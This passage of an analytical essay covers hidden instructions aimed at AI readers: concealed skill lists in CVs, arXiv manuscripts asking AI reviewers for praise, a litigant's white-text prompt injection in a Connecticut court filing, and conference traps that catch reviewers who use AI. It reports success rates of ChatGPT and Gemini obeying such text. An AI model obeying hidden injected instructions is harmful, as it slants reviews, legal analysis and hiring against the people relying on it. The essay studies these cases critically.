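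The researchers call this a conservative lower bound, but the detector can wrongly flag CVs as well as miss hidden text. In a manual check, about one in seven of the flagged CVs had been flagged for innocent reasons, such as decorative text or leftover watermarks. The researchers also checked 100 CVs that had passed both this detector and a second one, and found no hidden text. A sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%, which would mean more hidden text was missed than the detector found.

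In the longer of the two datasets, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Applicants were therefore hiding text, presumably to get past keyword searches, before employers commonly used language models.

In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, applicants had hidden lists of skills, job requirements or invented experience rather than instructions. This explains why ordinary injection detectors did badly in a test on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 had hidden text. PromptArmor found 7% of the CVs with hidden text and Meta's Prompt Guard found 5%. DataSentinel found 87%, but more than 99% of the CVs it flagged had no hidden text.

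Most of these CVs are therefore not prompt injections in the usual sense, and whether they deceive depends on what the hidden text states. An invented job is a lie whether or not the text is hidden. A hidden list of skills that the applicant really has doesn't mislead the screener about those skills, though hiding it may itself be deceptive, as with the supplier's honest request in white text. Zhang and colleagues measured whether text was hidden but not whether it was true, so their figures can't be used to work out how many applicants lied.

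Search Engine Journal reports that in July 2026 Ya'el Courtney, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, found instructions to AI in white 2.25-point type in several applications for a laboratory job. Some also told the AI not to reveal that the instruction existed.

When a CV contains hidden instructions, the likely losers are other applicants. *ResumeShield* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed once many did.

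### Requests for a good review

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in papers on the preprint server arXiv. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review, listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

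The three detailed schemes most clearly deceive the model, because they look like reviewing requirements from a journal or conference. The shortest commands contain no comparable claim about who wrote them, so for the model they are closer to the thief's open order, though the reviewer who pastes in the paper is misled about its contents.

Eighteen is a minimum, because authors could add an instruction for the review and remove it before posting the paper, and a public search finds only papers that still contain one. It is also unknown whether the instructions in these papers affected their reviews. In Lin's test, hidden instructions made no difference when he explicitly asked for a critical review, but he cites an earlier experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

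Some of the researchers defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin answers that a trap doesn't need to ask for praise, because an instruction to review a completely different paper would expose the reviewer just as well without helping the author. He classes hiding such instructions as a questionable research practice rather than the more serious category of misconduct, partly because their near-identical wording suggests that some authors copied it from one another without much thought.

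### The Connecticut court filing

Matthew Elliott was suing New York Bariatric Group, a medical company, in the Connecticut Superior Court without a lawyer. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion containing tiny white text instructing AI models to agree with the motion and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against him as a mistake to correct. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd gaps while reading the papers in print, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), written by the lawyer who first publicised the filings. The judge ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid more messages, including a greeting and a link to a cartoon.

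*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision of 6 August at length. Judge Spader found that Connecticut's new court rule on AI, which requires people to verify a model's output, did not cover someone who corrupts the input. He relied instead on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings and on the duty of candour.

The judge started from the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", which isn't true when a filing contains hidden text. He compared hidden text to a private message to the court, which is improper because the other side can't hear it and answer. Elliott could have addressed AI readers in visible words, so the judge treated the hiding as evidence of a malicious purpose.

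The instruction had no effect because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. The judge said that "the wrong lies in the attempt" and that the text could have misled any reader's software, including the opposing lawyers'. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* notes that he found no American precedent and drew on a Brazilian labour court, which had punished lawyers for similar white text in May 2026. He used Google's Gemini to translate that ruling.

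The sanction was narrow. Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must now file on paper at the clerk's office. His lawsuit continues, and he may still use AI to prepare his filings if he checks the results.

Elliott called the text an audit of whether the court used AI. In an email reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*, he argued that either no AI would read it and nothing would happen, or an AI would read it and the audit would succeed. He left out that a model that obeyed the instruction would have produced an analysis slanted in his favour. Asking for a harmless word in the output would have tested the same thing, and Lin makes the same point in answer to the researchers.

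### Traps for reviewers who use AI

Conference organisers have since hidden instructions of their own. NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots because that breaches confidentiality. For its 2026 meeting, the organisers hid instructions in papers for any language model to put certain stock phrases in its review, as described in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). ICML, another large AI conference, did something similar and caught hundreds of reviewers. It rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of its submissions, for violations of its rules on AI in reviewing.

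In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) tested hidden instructions on ChatGPT and Gemini, both to influence AI reviews and to defend against them. In the first version's 5,600 trials, ChatGPT followed the instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%, and instructions near the start of a paper worked best. A larger version appeared in *Scientometrics* in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, it used 100 real papers and produced 42,000 outputs. Some instructions made the review more or less favourable. The defensive ones made the model refuse the job, mark its text with Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, or send the reviewer to an outside web address that alerts the organiser.

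| Hidden instruction | Aim | Success on ChatGPT | Success on Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a favourable review | Help the author | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Refuse to review | Stop forbidden use | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Send the reviewer to an outside address | Identify the reviewer | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Mark the text with lookalike letters | Identify the review | 94.27% | 88.17% |

These defensive texts are prompt injections, because the reviewer using the model did not authorise them. They can also be deceptive, since the trap works only if the reviewer believes the review contains nothing beyond what they asked for. A definition limited to wrongful texts would exclude them, and an analyst would have to decide who was in the right before classifying anything. It is simpler to call them deceptive and ask separately whether the deception is justified, as people do with undercover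 policing.

The argument for these hidden instructions is that a reviewer who follows the rules never triggers them. The Transmitter quotes Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML effort, as saying that researchers gave it "overwhelming support". But the instructions can still harm honest people. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, sometimes converts papers to Word files when he reviews them, which can make hidden text visible. He rejected his first NeurIPS paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, and withdrew the rejection only after he found the same kind of text in a second paper. He also objects to treating reviewers as suspects.

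Stock phrases could also lead to false accusations, since people write them too. Suppose each of two phrases appears by chance in 1% of honest reviews, independently of the other. Both would appear in one honest review in 10,000, or seven or eight reviews at a conference that receives 75,000. Lookalike letters are better evidence because hardly anyone types them by accident, but the models inserted them less reliably.

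An instruction to refuse doesn't need to be hidden. Organisers could print it at the top of every paper, where it would notify reviewers as well as instruct their software.

### Open directions to machines

Websites have openly given instructions to machines since 1994, when crawlers (programs that collect pages for search engines) began to follow a file called robots.txt. The file is at a standard public address and lists which parts of the site particular crawlers may fetch. Crawlers can ignore the file. When the Internet Engineering Task Force made the format a standard in 2022, it noted that the format is not a form of access control.

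Few visitors see this file, and it usually serves the site owner's interests, but it isn't an injection because the company that runs a crawler decides in advance whether to honour it. It also doesn't misrepresent its source or purpose. Such notices can also have legal effect. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, the owner of a work published online can use machine-readable means to reserve it from text and data mining.

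### Concealment, self-interest or harm

The documented texts differ in whom they keep in the dark and whom they benefit.

| Text | Hidden from | Serves the writer? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler rules | Nobody who looks | Usually | Crawlers leave some pages alone |
| Prompts behind summary buttons | Users who don't inspect the link | Yes | Not measured |
| White text in CVs | Recruiters | Yes | Can push other applicants down |
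| Requests for good reviews | Reviewers and editors | Yes | Not measured for the 18 papers |
| Elliott's motion | The judge and the other side | Yes | None on the ruling |
| Conference traps | Reviewers | No direct gain | Exposed rule-breakers, and led Auer to blame innocent authors |

Judge Spader's argument for using concealment as the test of deception is that people can dispute a text they can see, and a writer with an honest purpose seldom needs to hide it from them. Concealment is also easy to check by comparing the extracted text with the displayed page. But a rule against all text that the page doesn't show would ban many harmless texts, such as image descriptions for blind users, along with the white text in a CV.

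Self-interest explains why the honeypot and audit defences fail. Lin uses it together with concealment, and the two criteria sort the cases in the table well. Self-interest alone is far too broad, because almost all advertising is self-interested. It also misses sabotage, since a prankster who hides an order to delete files may gain nothing.

People who would classify hidden instructions by the harm they cause can argue that the law should leave people alone until they hurt somebody. On this view, hidden text matters in a job application because another candidate may lose an interview, and in an assistant's memory because the user may take bad medical or financial advice. But hardly anyone has measured these harms, and a rule that applied only after harm occurred would have let Elliott continue until a lawyer's software followed his instructions. Consumer law avoids this problem by judging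 a practice by its likely effects.

Concealment seems the best starting point, provided that it means hiding text from someone who relies on the document and would want to know about it. That includes text hidden from the opposing lawyer, the recruiter or the user who clicks a button, but not crawler rules or image descriptions. Self-interest then helps to show what the writer wanted, and the likely harm affects how severe the response should be. The conference traps count as concealment, so their organisers owe a justification, which would be stronger if they announced beforehand that papers may contain such text. Reviewers still wouldn't know the wording, and somebody in Auer's position would have no reason to blame the authors.
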